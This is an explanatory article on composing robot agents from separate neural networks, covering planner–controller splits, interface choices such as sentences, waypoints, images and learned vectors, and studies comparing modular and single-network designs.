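# Building one agent from several neural networks, and keeping the networks coordinated

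## What the networks in a composed agent do

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. A robot arm or a program that plays a video game can be an agent. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a closed loop in which sensors measure the body and its surroundings, a model encodes the measurements and selects an action, motors carry it out, and the next measurements record what happened. One neural network can cover most of that loop, or a builder can divide the loop among several networks, each with its own job. Each of these networks is called a module, and whatever one module passes to another (words, coordinates, an image, a list of numbers) is the interface between them.

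### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A basic unit multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products, and passes the sum through a curve that flattens at both ends, such as $y = \tanh(\sum_i w_i x_i)$. Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A network encodes the input it has received as a list of numbers called a representation. Current networks have billions of weights and more elaborate units, but they train on the same principle as small ones.

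Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, such as the squared difference between the output and the desired output. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would change as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the error at the last layer and working backward, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each earlier unit contributed to the error.

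Nothing in this procedure has to stop at the edge of a network. If network A's output $a$ is an input to network B, whose output is $b$, then the gradient of the loss $L$ for a weight in A is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_A} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\cdot\frac{\partial b}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial w_A}.$$

The middle factor measures how B's output changes with A's. It comes from B's weights, so the quality of that factor limits how well A can be trained.

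Nguyen and Widrow, in *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), trained a network to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. They could measure the error only in the trailer's final position and angle, because nobody could supply the correct steering for each step. They also couldn't send an error backward through a real truck, so they first trained an emulator, a network that predicts the truck's next position from its present position and the steering signal. Then they sent the final error back through the emulator, step by step, into the steering network. After about 20,000 backups, the typical sideways error was about 3 percent of a truck length, and the typical error in angle was about 7 degrees. Researchers now use the term "world model" for a network that, like the emulator, predicts what will happen after an action.

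Modules can be trained in sequence, where the builder trains one, freezes it, and then uses it to help train the next. Joint training adjusts several modules at the same time. The builder can let gradients flow between them or block the gradients with a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a signal forward but no gradients back. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a robot model that uses a stop-gradient to keep the training of a small action-producing network from altering the large network that feeds into it.

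A policy maps observations to actions, and imitation learning trains one on recordings of people demonstrating the task, often by steering the robot remotely. The loss measures how far the network's actions differ from theirs, so training requires no score for success. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, pre-trained a robot policy this way on more than 10,000 hours of data. They note that recordings of skilled work contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them has few examples of recovering from mistakes to learn from. They therefore train first on broad data of mixed quality and then on carefully chosen demonstrations.

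Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so training maximizes $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one. A robot that executes 50 actions a second completes 100 steps in two seconds, but clearing a table takes much longer. This is one reason to add a second network that sets nearer goals.

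### Perception, goals and control

Perception turns raw sensor readings into a representation that other modules can use. Goal-setting determines what the agent should try to achieve next. Control turns that goal and the current observation into actions. A single network may fill two of these roles.

The networks' roles require them to work in different terms and at different speeds. *Hierarchical Control*, a textbook section, illustrates this with a delivery robot whose layers are ordinary programs. The top layer holds a list of named places to visit. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them to the middle layer, with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer, which has no place names, steers toward the coordinates, turns left when a whisker sensor touches something, and reports back only whether it has arrived. Each layer treats the one below as if it were the robot's body,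 and the lower layers run much faster.

Goal-setting networks are either planners or critics. A planner outputs subgoals, which are intermediate targets that the controller pursues. A critic outputs a number that predicts how good or bad the future will be from a given state. If the number measures badness, the critic is also called a "cost network". The controller takes the planner's output as input whenever the agent runs, whereas a critic is often used earlier, to supply the gradient that trains the controller.

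Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, built an early example for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a signal that the pole had tipped too far or the cart had run out of track. Their critic estimated $z$, the inverse of the number of steps left before failure. Since that number falls by one each step, the training target at step $t$ is $1/(1 + 1/\hat z_{t+1})$, where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the critic's own estimate one step later. At failure the target is 1. A controller that never fails would hold $z$ at zero, so they treated any critic output above zero as an error and sent it back through the critic to its action input, and from there into the controller. Eighteen of twenty runs ended with a balanced pole.

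### One second of clearing a table

Suppose a user asks a robot arm to clear a table but to take only the trash and leave the dishes. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the robotics company Physical Intelligence from a planner and a controller. The planner is a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that answers in text. The controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM extended and trained to output robot actions. The system uses the π0 model of Black and colleagues as its controller. π0 has a backbone, which is a large pretrained network with 3 billion weights, and an action expert, which is a network with 300 million weights attached to the backbone to produce continuous actions quickly. The planner and the controller each contain a camera network, an image encoder that turns each picture into vectors,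 so both work from the images directly.

At the start of the second, the planner takes the encoded images and the user's request and writes a short command, such as "pick up the paper cup". Paper cups count as trash here, and reusable plastic cups count as dishes. The controller receives the images, the arm's joint angles and that command, but not the user's request. If the planner names the wrong cup, the controller cannot detect the error from its inputs.

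Black and colleagues timed the controller on a consumer graphics card, using images from three cameras. Encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, running the backbone takes 32, and producing the actions takes 27, for a total of 73 milliseconds. The action expert uses a procedure called flow matching, which refines random numbers into a chunk of 50 actions in ten steps. At 50 actions a second, the chunk covers one second of movement.

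The arm executes only the first 25 actions in the chunk. After half a second, the controller runs again on new images and the same command, and a new chunk replaces the unused half of the old one. Between runs, the arm moves without correction from the cameras. On two slower arms, which execute 20 actions a second, the controller runs every 0.8 seconds. The planner runs again after a full second. The cup may now be in the gripper, and the next command may be to drop it in the bin. If the user had called out "leave it alone" during that second, the planner would have run immediately.

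The command from planner to controller is by far the narrowest interface in this chain, with only five words in the table example. *RoboQuest* (2026), which fine-tunes a later model of the same family in simulation, gives typical sizes for the chain's input and output. The input is three color images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 450,000 numbers. The output for one second of movement is 20 actions of 12 numbers each, or 240 numbers.

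### From sense-plan-act to paired models

Robot builders divided agents into parts long before the parts were neural networks. After Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, the usual division was sense-plan-act. As Gat (1998) describes it in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a sensing system turned sensor readings into a model of the world, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system ran the plan much as a computer runs a program. Information flowed in only one direction. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. If a step had an unexpected result, the later steps could still run in a situation the plan had not allowed for.

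Rodney Brooks of MIT objected to dividing a robot's control system into a chain of sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, pointed out that such a robot can't work until every link exists, and that a change to one link must either leave its interfaces alone or spread to its neighbors. He divided the system by behavior instead. One layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. The lowest layer was a complete control system by itself, and each higher layer could override signals in the layers beneath. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, added that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date. His layers were small hand-designed state machines, not neural networks.

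They produced quick robots that avoided collisions, but then progress stalled. Gat found no record that Herbert, a robot built on this plan to fetch soda cans, ever completed the task flawlessly. He also quotes a complaint that nobody could design the layers independently because higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. Several groups then reached the same compromise, which used a slow planner, a fast controller, and a sequencer between them that selected the controller's current behavior. Brooks's remark about interfaces still applies to that design, and it probably applies even more to neural networks, since retraining a network can change the meaning of every number it passes on.

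The truck and pole systems date from the same years. Unlike the hand-built systems, they let one module's errors train another. Later work extended this approach to other arrangements, including feudal reinforcement learning, in which managers set tasks for workers below them, and Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), in which a controller could practice inside a learned simulation.

Large language models then supplied a planner that nobody had to write by hand. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, traces this approach from SayCan, which checked a language model's plans against scores for what the robot could do, to Hi Robot. Pairing a VLM planner with a VLA controller is now common, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* divides the work the same way. Many groups build only the planner and use an existing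 controller, according to *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey. However, the controller does not always depend on the plan. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the planner outputs waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. The controller also has access to the planner's encoding of the images and the instruction, and in designs of this kind ordinary training does not force the controller to rely on the plan.

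### Failures between working parts

The gripper may close without picking up the paper cup. Gao and colleagues list several possible causes of a missed grasp: an out-of-date estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip, or a movement that came too late. Such a fault may lie within one module. An agent can also fail in two main ways even when each module does well on its own test.

Distribution mismatch occurs when a module receives inputs in use that differ from those it was trained on. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the controller trains on the correct instructions from a dataset but in use receives whatever the planner generates. A controller trained on "pick up the paper cup" may fail on "tidy that away", although a person would accept either command. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in Hi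 Robot, where only the training examples connect the planner to what the controller can actually do.

Objective mismatch occurs when a module gets better at its own training objective without helping the whole agent. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They took a world model that earned the agent a reward of 176 on the cart-and-pole task, and searched for changes to the model's last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The altered model predicted slightly better than the original, but the reward fell to 98. This was a deliberate attack, so it proves only that such models exist. They also trained 1,000 models for the task in the normal way. Among these models, reward tended to rise with accuracy on expert runs, but showed no clear relation to accuracy across the whole range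 of states.

Jordan and Jacobs had already run into early forms of both problems in their pole-balancing task. Each change to the controller altered how long the pole would stay up, so a critic trained on the old controller's runs went out of date. They therefore kept training the critic throughout, at a higher learning rate than the controller. The controller's action also depended entirely on the state, so the critic could predict failure well from the state alone, with arbitrary weights on its action input. The gradient it sent to the controller would then be meaningless. They made this less likely by tripling the learning rate on the action input.

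## Deciding whether to split the agent, and where

An agent made of one network has no interface between modules, so it cannot fail because one module uses another's output incorrectly. Splitting the agent adds that risk, so it should also bring a benefit.

### What each design offers

Speed is a common reason to split. A robot arm may need a new action every 20 milliseconds, while a model large enough to plan a meal can take seconds to answer. With two networks, the small one can keep the arm moving while the large one plans. Another reason is that the two tasks need different training data. Planning draws on text and images, which are plentiful on the web, but movement usually has to be learned from recordings of robots, which are scarce. A builder can also replace one network without retraining the other, as long as the messages between them keep the same meaning. If those messages are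 in words, a person can read them to trace mistakes. For example, if the planner outputs "pick up the plastic cup" when the user wanted that cup left alone, the mistake began in the planner.

The main drawback of splitting an agent is lost information. In the table-clearing robot, the five-word command omits most of the user's request and most of what the planner inferred from the images. Inside a single network, later layers can use anything that earlier layers encoded, and training can adjust every weight toward the final result. Separate networks can also be mismatched, for instance when the planner outputs a command for a movement that the controller never learned.

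The benefit of inspection depends on how the builder trains the modules. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) points out that when connected modules are trained as a single system, nothing forces each one to take on its intended role, so a module labeled "planner" may end up doing part of the controller's work.

### How many examples each design needs

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) makes a formal case for splitting a self-driving system into modules. It compares this approach with end-to-end training, which fits a single network to pairs of sensor readings and driving commands. In the split system, each module has a definite meaning, such as a vehicle detector, and can train on its own labels.

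Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first consider how many examples it takes to check a finished system. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is $\epsilon$, and a tester wants to tell a system that fails at that rate from one that fails twice as often. The worse system fails on average once in $1/(2\epsilon)$ examples, so with far fewer examples than that, the tester will probably see no failures from either system. Checking therefore takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

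Modules offer a way around this if a serious failure requires several things to go wrong at once. Let $z_2$ be the event that a vehicle is in a dangerous position, and $z_1$ the event that the detector misses a vehicle. The probability of a collision is then

$$P[z_2]\cdot P[z_1 \mid z_2] \le P[z_2]\cdot P[z_1].$$

The inequality assumes that the detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than vehicles in general. They defend this on the grounds that a car directly ahead is close and easy to see. More generally, suppose a failure $g$ requires $T$ events together, and each event is at most $c$ times as likely when the earlier ones have happened. Then

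$$P[g] \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P[z_t].$$

With three events of probability $10^{-6}$ each and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By their formula, roughly 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would be enough to show that each has a probability below $10^{-6}$, with 95 percent confidence overall. Checking an end-to-end system to the same standard would take on the order of $10^{18}$ examples.

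The argument applies only when both modules must fail at once for the system to fail. This is true of a camera and a radar that back each other up, but not of a planner and a controller in series. The arm fails if either of them fails, so their failure rates roughly add. If each fails 5 percent of the time, the arm can fail up to 10 percent of the time. The builder also has to supply $c$ from prior knowledge. An oddly shaped truck might defeat both the camera and the radar, and measuring how often that happens means waiting for rare joint failures, a wait the method was supposed to avoid.

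For the whole system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add up the modules' failure rates, double the sum, and add the probability that the system fails although every module worked. They assume this last term is close to zero and give a tire explosion as an example. Objective mismatch belongs in the same term, since the agent fails even though each module does its job. Distribution mismatch makes the other terms inaccurate, because a failure rate measured on a module's own test data does not hold for the inputs it receives in use. The argument therefore leaves out much of what a split can add to the risk. The argument also matters little when failures are common, since $1/\epsilon$ is only ten for a robot arm that fails one trial in ten.

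Later theory studies language models that write out intermediate steps, where one function produces each step from the ones before it. The number of examples a learner needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps if it sees only the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that this growth disappears when the learner sees every step, for any family of functions with a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different patterns the family can fit).

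However, labels for the steps do not always help. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of step functions whose final answer after two steps is always the same. A learner can get that answer right without any examples but may need a great many to learn the step itself. For an agent, labels at an interface are therefore worth collecting only if the outcome depends on what they record. Both results concern one function applied repeatedly, so they apply to a planner and a controller only by analogy.

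### Where end-to-end learning breaks down

Glasmachers studied the same question with small experiments. He built a module of 94 weights that had to copy one of ten possible inputs to its output through a layer of four units. One module learned this easily. When he stacked several and trained them together from random weights, the training time grew about tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to succeed within the limit of a billion gradient computations.

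He then placed the same modules on top of a network that recognizes handwritten digits with about 99.3 percent accuracy on its own. With one extra module, accuracy was nearly 99 percent. With two, only three of ten runs learned to recognize all ten digits, and with four, no run learned anything. Each module's gradient passes through all the modules after it, so while those modules are still random, the gradient gives almost no useful information about how to adjust the module.

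His last experiment is closer to an agent. A simulated robot from the board game RoboRally had to choose five moves in advance. A world model predicted the result of each move, and an action selector used those predictions to improve its choices. The selector needed an accurate world model, which in turn needed the selector to visit useful places. When the two were trained together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned only to turn on the spot to avoid penalties. When they were trained one after the other, the world model learned well from random moves, and the selector then learned well from the finished world model.

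Glasmachers calls these problems somewhat contrived. Training breaks down only when there are several untrained modules in a row, which is rare in current robot models. π0, for example, adds one new action expert to a backbone already trained on images and text. But pretraining only part of the chain may not be enough. When Glasmachers gave the digit network well-tuned filters and left four random modules on top, training still failed. His remedy is to train modules one at a time, which leaves open whether the finished agent needs to run as separate networks.

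### Modular and undivided agents on a navigation task

*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) tested whether splitting an agent into several networks helps when it learns by reinforcement. The task comes from earlier work with macaques. A target appears on the ground 1 to 4 meters away and vanishes after 0.3 seconds. The agent steers toward the remembered spot and earns a reward only if it stops within 65 centimeters of it. There are no lasting landmarks, so the agent has to keep a running estimate of its position, called a belief, from noisy speed readings and its last action.

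Each agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated their value. In the undivided version of each, a single recurrent network (a network with memory) computed both the belief and the output. The modular version had a recurrent network followed by one without memory. Keeping track of position takes memory, so only the first module could compute an accurate belief. In the modular critic, only the second module received the action, so the first could not compute the action's value. The actor had no equivalent restriction, so its modules' roles were less strictly separated.

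The modular design did not have the advantage of size. *Neural network modularity*, Zhang's tutorial based on the study, gives the undivided actor 220 recurrent units, and the modular actor 128 recurrent units followed by two layers of 300 ordinary units. Each actor has about 200,000 weights.

Zhang and colleagues trained all four combinations of modular and undivided actors and critics for 10,000 trials, with eight random seeds each. On the training task, agents with modular critics reached near-perfect accuracy sooner and varied less from seed to seed, though the undivided agents also became accurate by the end. The fully modular agent then did better on two new tasks, one that changed how strongly the joystick moved the agent and one that pushed the agent off course at random.

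These modules trained together by backpropagation and passed each other vectors, so they could share information with little loss. The experiment supports building a division into the architecture, but it doesn't test separate training or a narrow interface. The division also matched the structure of the task. Zhang and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, that no built-in preference helps on every task. A division in the wrong place could slow learning.

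### One network that reasons and acts

Lin, Nai and colleagues (2026), in *OneTwoVLA*, argue against dual systems, which pair a planner with a separate controller. In their view, neither network has enough information about what the other can do, and a slow planner's advice may be out of date when it arrives. They trained a version of π0 to do both jobs. At each step, the model first outputs one of two markers. One starts a passage of text with a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of progress and the next step. The other starts a chunk of actions that takes the latest text into account. The model writes new text only at key moments, such as when it finishes a subtask, makes an error or hears from a person.

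They compared it with π0 fine-tuned on the same data, and with a dual system modeled on Hi Robot. In that system, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short commands at fixed intervals, and a copy of π0, fine-tuned on such commands, executed them. Each system had 20 trials at each of three tasks: cooking tomato and egg, dipping food in a hotpot, and mixing cocktails.

| | π0 alone | Dual system | OneTwoVLA |
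| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato and egg | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| Hotpot | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Cocktail | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| Average | 57% | 63% | 87% |
| Recovered from an error | 8 of 14 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Handled a person's request | not tested | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Some of the dual system's failures fit the argument well. The planner sent the controller an instruction to add green onion when there was none on the table. When the oil bottle slipped from the gripper, the planner reported it only after the arm had reached the pouring position, and the controller had little training in recovering from there.

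However, the two systems differ in more than the number of networks. OneTwoVLA learned its reasoning from annotated demonstrations of these tasks, while in the dual system only the controller was fine-tuned on them. This difference in training may explain part of the 24-point gap, and calling the planner on a fixed schedule may explain another part. A fairer test would use a planner built for robots, as Google DeepMind did when it compared one network with two for Gemini Robotics 1.5. The error counts are also too small to tell the systems apart.

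A further experiment weakens the argument that different jobs need separate networks because they learn from different data. Lin and colleagues trained the single model on an additional 16,000 synthetic examples of images and text. Average success rose from 10 to 70 percent on four tasks with instructions absent from the robot data. But OneTwoVLA is still partly divided, since it keeps π0's action expert. The robot also stands still for two to three seconds whenever the model reasons, and Lin and colleagues suggest that future designs let reasoning and action run at the same time.

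### A general-purpose model with no learned controller

Until 2026, even builders who wanted a single network assumed that it had to learn from robot data. The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 challenged this. Astra is a general model for computer use, software, science and professional work (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier general models gave high-level instructions to a robotics model. Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialized VLAs. In an Nvidia study on simulated tasks, an agent running Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time, against 51.0 percent for specialized models (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). OpenAI has since moved its robotics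 researchers onto other teams (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

Results on real robot arms were more uneven. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Astra supplied the gripper positions, and a conventional calculation called inverse kinematics converted them into joint angles. When Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds.

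Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded in 90 percent of trials on an object-selection test when it controlled the arms directly from camera images, compared with 30 percent for a classical control program. When Astra could only choose among predefined motions based on text descriptions, its success rate was 25 percent on an easier test. Each episode of direct control cost about $5. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports another trial, in which Astra put a pen in a holder, that took four hours and cost $55.

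*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach more systematically. It uses one VLM with no robot training. The same network plans subgoals, proposes moves, watches for problems, checks results and keeps notes, with a different prompt for each role. A move might be "forward by 12.2 millimeters" or "close the gripper". A conventional controller with no learned weights turns each move into motion and measures what the arm actually did.

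They ran it on simulated tabletop tasks with a small, fast VLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compared it with VLAs fine-tuned for those tasks, including π0.5, a successor to π0.

| | Original tasks | Objects moved | Task changed | Average over all changes | Seconds per original task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 63.3% | 5.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 51.2% | 5.7 |
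| MotorMind | 66.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 53.8% | 223.4 |

The last average also includes reworded instructions and altered objects, which the fine-tuned VLAs handled well. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 scored zero throughout. The specialized models were much better and nearly 40 times faster on tasks they had trained for, but MotorMind held up better when the layout or the task changed. On a real arm, MotorMind placed objects correctly in 95 percent of 120 trials. In half of those trials, a person moved or replaced things.

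These results weaken the case for a separate learned controller on slow tabletop tasks, because a general model can choose reasonable movements without any robot recordings. Speed is still a problem, though. Astra took 8.7 seconds per query in Li and colleagues' tests, and an arm running at 50 actions a second needs more than 400 actions in that time. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher quoted by Williams, also expects robots to need a small local model in case the internet connection fails. For now, Astra may be more useful as a second network. Huxiu reports that success rose from 5.83 to 25.83 percent when Astra vetted the actions that a VLA proposed.

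MotorMind also keeps the VLM separate from the conventional controller, which made the VLM easy to replace. Switching to GPT-6 Sol, a stronger and slower model, raised success on the original tasks from 66.7 to 83.3 percent without any retraining. The division into roles within the VLM mattered too, as success fell to zero when Li and colleagues removed the planning role. But the other roles rely on the planner's subgoals, so a system designed without a planner might do better.

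### Choosing where to cut

A reasonable procedure starts from one network and adds a cut only for a specific reason.

1. List how often each output has to change, and time the network on the hardware the agent will use. π0 produces its actions in chunks, so it can keep up without a further split. If the network is too slow, cut between the outputs that can wait and those that can't.
2. See whether a conventional program can do the work below the cut. Inverse kinematics needs no training data. It only gets the gripper to a position, however, and tasks that depend on contact and force, such as fitting the puzzle piece, may still need a learned controller.
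3. Write down what the module below the cut has to know. If a short command leaves out something important, widen the interface, give the module its own camera images, or move the cut. Toropov's preset motions were probably too narrow an interface.
4. Check that labels exist for whatever crosses the cut, and that the outcome depends on it. Without labels, the builder will have to train the modules together or find another training signal.
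5. If the agent must fail too rarely for direct testing, add modules that can catch each other's errors. A longer chain of modules that all have to work will make the problem worse.
6. Train an undivided agent on the same data and compare the two on the whole task. In Lin and colleagues' tomato-and-egg trials, adding a planner to π0 lowered success from 70 to 55 percent.

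## Choosing what the planner passes to the controller

After deciding how to split the agent into a planner and a controller, a builder must choose what form the planner's subgoals will take. Most systems use a sentence, a set of coordinates, an image of the desired state, or a learned vector, which is a list of numbers that gets its meaning only from training. The choice limits how much information the planner can pass to the controller. It also affects whether a person can check the subgoal and whether the controller's errors can help train the planner.

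### One subgoal in four forms

Suppose the table-clearing robot should pick up the paper cup next. The table shows that subgoal in each form, with illustrative numbers.

| Interface | The subgoal | Can a person read it? | Can gradients pass through it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | "pick up the paper cup" | Yes | No |
| Waypoint | Move the gripper to (0.42 m, −0.10 m, 0.06 m), pointing down; close it; take 20 steps | Yes, with a view of the scene | Only if the planner outputs continuous numbers |
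| Image | A picture from each camera, with the gripper closed around the cup and the dishes where they are now | Yes | In principle, at a high cost |
| Learned vector | (0.31, −1.24, 0.07, …), continuing for hundreds of numbers | No | Yes, unless the builder adds a stop-gradient |

A sentence from the planner, such as "pick up the cup", identifies the object and stays correct if someone slides the cup across the table, but it leaves out the geometry. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, give the example of "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Coordinates specify the place, angle and timing of the movement, but if the cup moves, they send the gripper to an empty spot unless the controller corrects the movement using its own cameras. A point in a camera image is less specific than coordinates because it has no depth.

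An image shows the whole arrangement, including things that are hard to put into words, such as how a neatly folded shirt should look. It leaves out the force to apply and the path to take, and it includes details that don't matter, such as the exact position of a dish nobody needs to move. A learned vector can carry whatever mix of this information proves useful in training, but a builder who retrains the planner may have to retrain the controller too.

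The last column of the table follows from the chain rule, which can carry an error in the arm's movement back to the planner's weights only if a small change in those weights produces a small change in the planner's output. A planner that writes a sentence picks each word from a fixed list. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change which word it picks, so the gradient is zero. The same is true of coordinates if the planner writes them as text or picks them from numbered bins. Pixels vary continuously, but many image generators refine a picture over many steps, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. A builder can still train a sentence-writing planner on results, by trial and error or by comparing better and worse outputs, but this gives a coarser signal.

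### What a controller gains from more than words

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, measured how much a planner loses when it can send only sentences about the task. They trained VLA controllers to accept six styles of command, all written as text:

- a whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
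- a subtask, such as "reach for the carrot"
- a motion, such as "move left"
- a trace, which lists the pixels the gripper should pass through
- a point, such as "grasp at [x, y]"
- a combination of these

Robot recordings rarely come with labels this detailed, so Chen and colleagues generated them. Several networks located the objects and the gripper in each video, and Google's Gemini model then wrote commands that fit the movement. This turned 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. For each training frame, the controller received one randomly chosen suitable command.

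In the first test, a person acted as the planner and could send a new command at most once every two seconds. When the person could use any style of command, the robot completed nearly every task. Success was lower with only one style, but every style did better than the whole-task label that ordinary VLAs use. Points and traces worked best for objects whose names the controller had not learned. Motions worked best for spatial tasks and were the best single style overall, even though a command like "move left" contains little information. The controller had learned what usually comes next in such a scene, so with an empty gripper it moved left and down toward an object. Subtasks were reliable for familiar steps but were not the best style in any group of tasks.

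Because a person understands the scene well, this test separates the effect of the interface from that of the planner. The next test used a VLM, Gemini 3.0, as the planner. The model saw its past commands and the resulting images, and it could change command styles when a command failed. A second version had the same history and similar instructions but could send only subtasks. The score was the average share of each task's steps that the robot completed.

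| | Average task progress |
| --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, with no planner | 48% |
| Planner limited to subtasks | 64% |
| Planner with several styles, no written reasoning | 78% |
| Planner with several styles and written reasoning | 84% |

The gain over subtask language alone was 20 points. Most of it came from the wider choice of commands, since the planner reached 78 percent even without written reasoning. The gain was 5 points on one pot-stacking task but 50 points when the robot had to put a screw on a plate.

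The screw task shows how a correct sentence can fail. In one trial, the planner sent "grasp the screw", and the arm picked up a toy corn cob. The planner detected the mistake, had the arm release the corn, and sent "grasp the screw" again. The arm picked up the corn again, and on the next attempt it picked up a mushroom. The planner had located the screw but had no way to pass the location to the controller. A command to move up and left would probably have worked.

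Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller VLM as the planner. On a different set of tasks, the system with this planner reached 84.6 percent success, compared with 50.5 percent for OpenVLA alone. The system added a planner and written reasoning as well as a richer interface, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the interface's effect.

When the planner has more kinds of commands to choose from, it also has to predict which one the controller will follow. Sometimes the controller picked up an object it had just put down, after the planner had moved on to the next step. Telling the arm to move away without grasping might have prevented this, but the planner had trouble finding that strategy. Gemini was also poor at writing traces, so Chen and colleagues removed them from its options.

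### When the words and the movement come apart

In the screw trial, the planner wrote the right sentence but the arm made the wrong movement. The arm can also do something sensible while the planner's sentence describes something else, which gives anyone reading the log a false account of what the robot did. Both failures happen because the builder trains the planner to write the right sentence and the controller to copy the right movement, but neither loss measures whether the sentence matches the movement.

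*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (April 2026) tests a direct remedy. The planner is a small VLM and the controller is a small VLA. Each learned separately from Language Table, a dataset in which a robot arm pushes colored blocks and people describe each short movement. A third network then scores how well a sentence fits a movement. It encodes the image and the movement together as a vector $m$, and the sentence as a vector $t$. For a batch of $N$ matching pairs, it minimizes

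$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(m_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(m_i, t_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau$ is a learned scale. The loss is low when each movement is closer to its own sentence than to the others. A matching term does the same for each sentence, and a further term keeps the vectors from all becoming alike.

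Next, the agent produces several pairs for the same scene, each with a sentence and a movement. The scoring network picks the best and worst pairs, and the planner is trained to prefer the sentence from the best pair. Only the planner's weights change. This avoids the zero gradient because the planner learns from a ranking, which doesn't require differentiating the controller's output.

| | Word overlap with people's descriptions (ROUGE) | Average movement error | Similarity of direction |
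| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller given people's own descriptions | n/a | 0.158 | −0.029 |
| Planner before alignment training | 0.405 | 0.164 | −0.044 |
| After, with the scoring network above | 0.300 | 0.163 | −0.035 |
| After, with a scorer that ignores movement | 0.307 | 0.163 | −0.035 |

The alignment training made almost no difference to the movements, reducing the error by 0.001 when the reported spread was about 0.04. The planner's wording moved further from people's descriptions, which isn't necessarily a fault, since many sentences can describe the same push. A more serious problem is that a general image-and-text scorer, which has no information about the movement, did equally well.

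The controller may explain the weak result. A direction score of 1 would mean that its movements pointed the same way as the demonstrator's, and 0 means no relation. The score was close to zero even when the controller received people's own descriptions, so better sentences had little chance to help. The experiment provides a way to measure how well words match movement, but there are no reported task success rates, and so no evidence yet that raising that measure makes a better robot.

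### Waypoints that arrived late and had little effect

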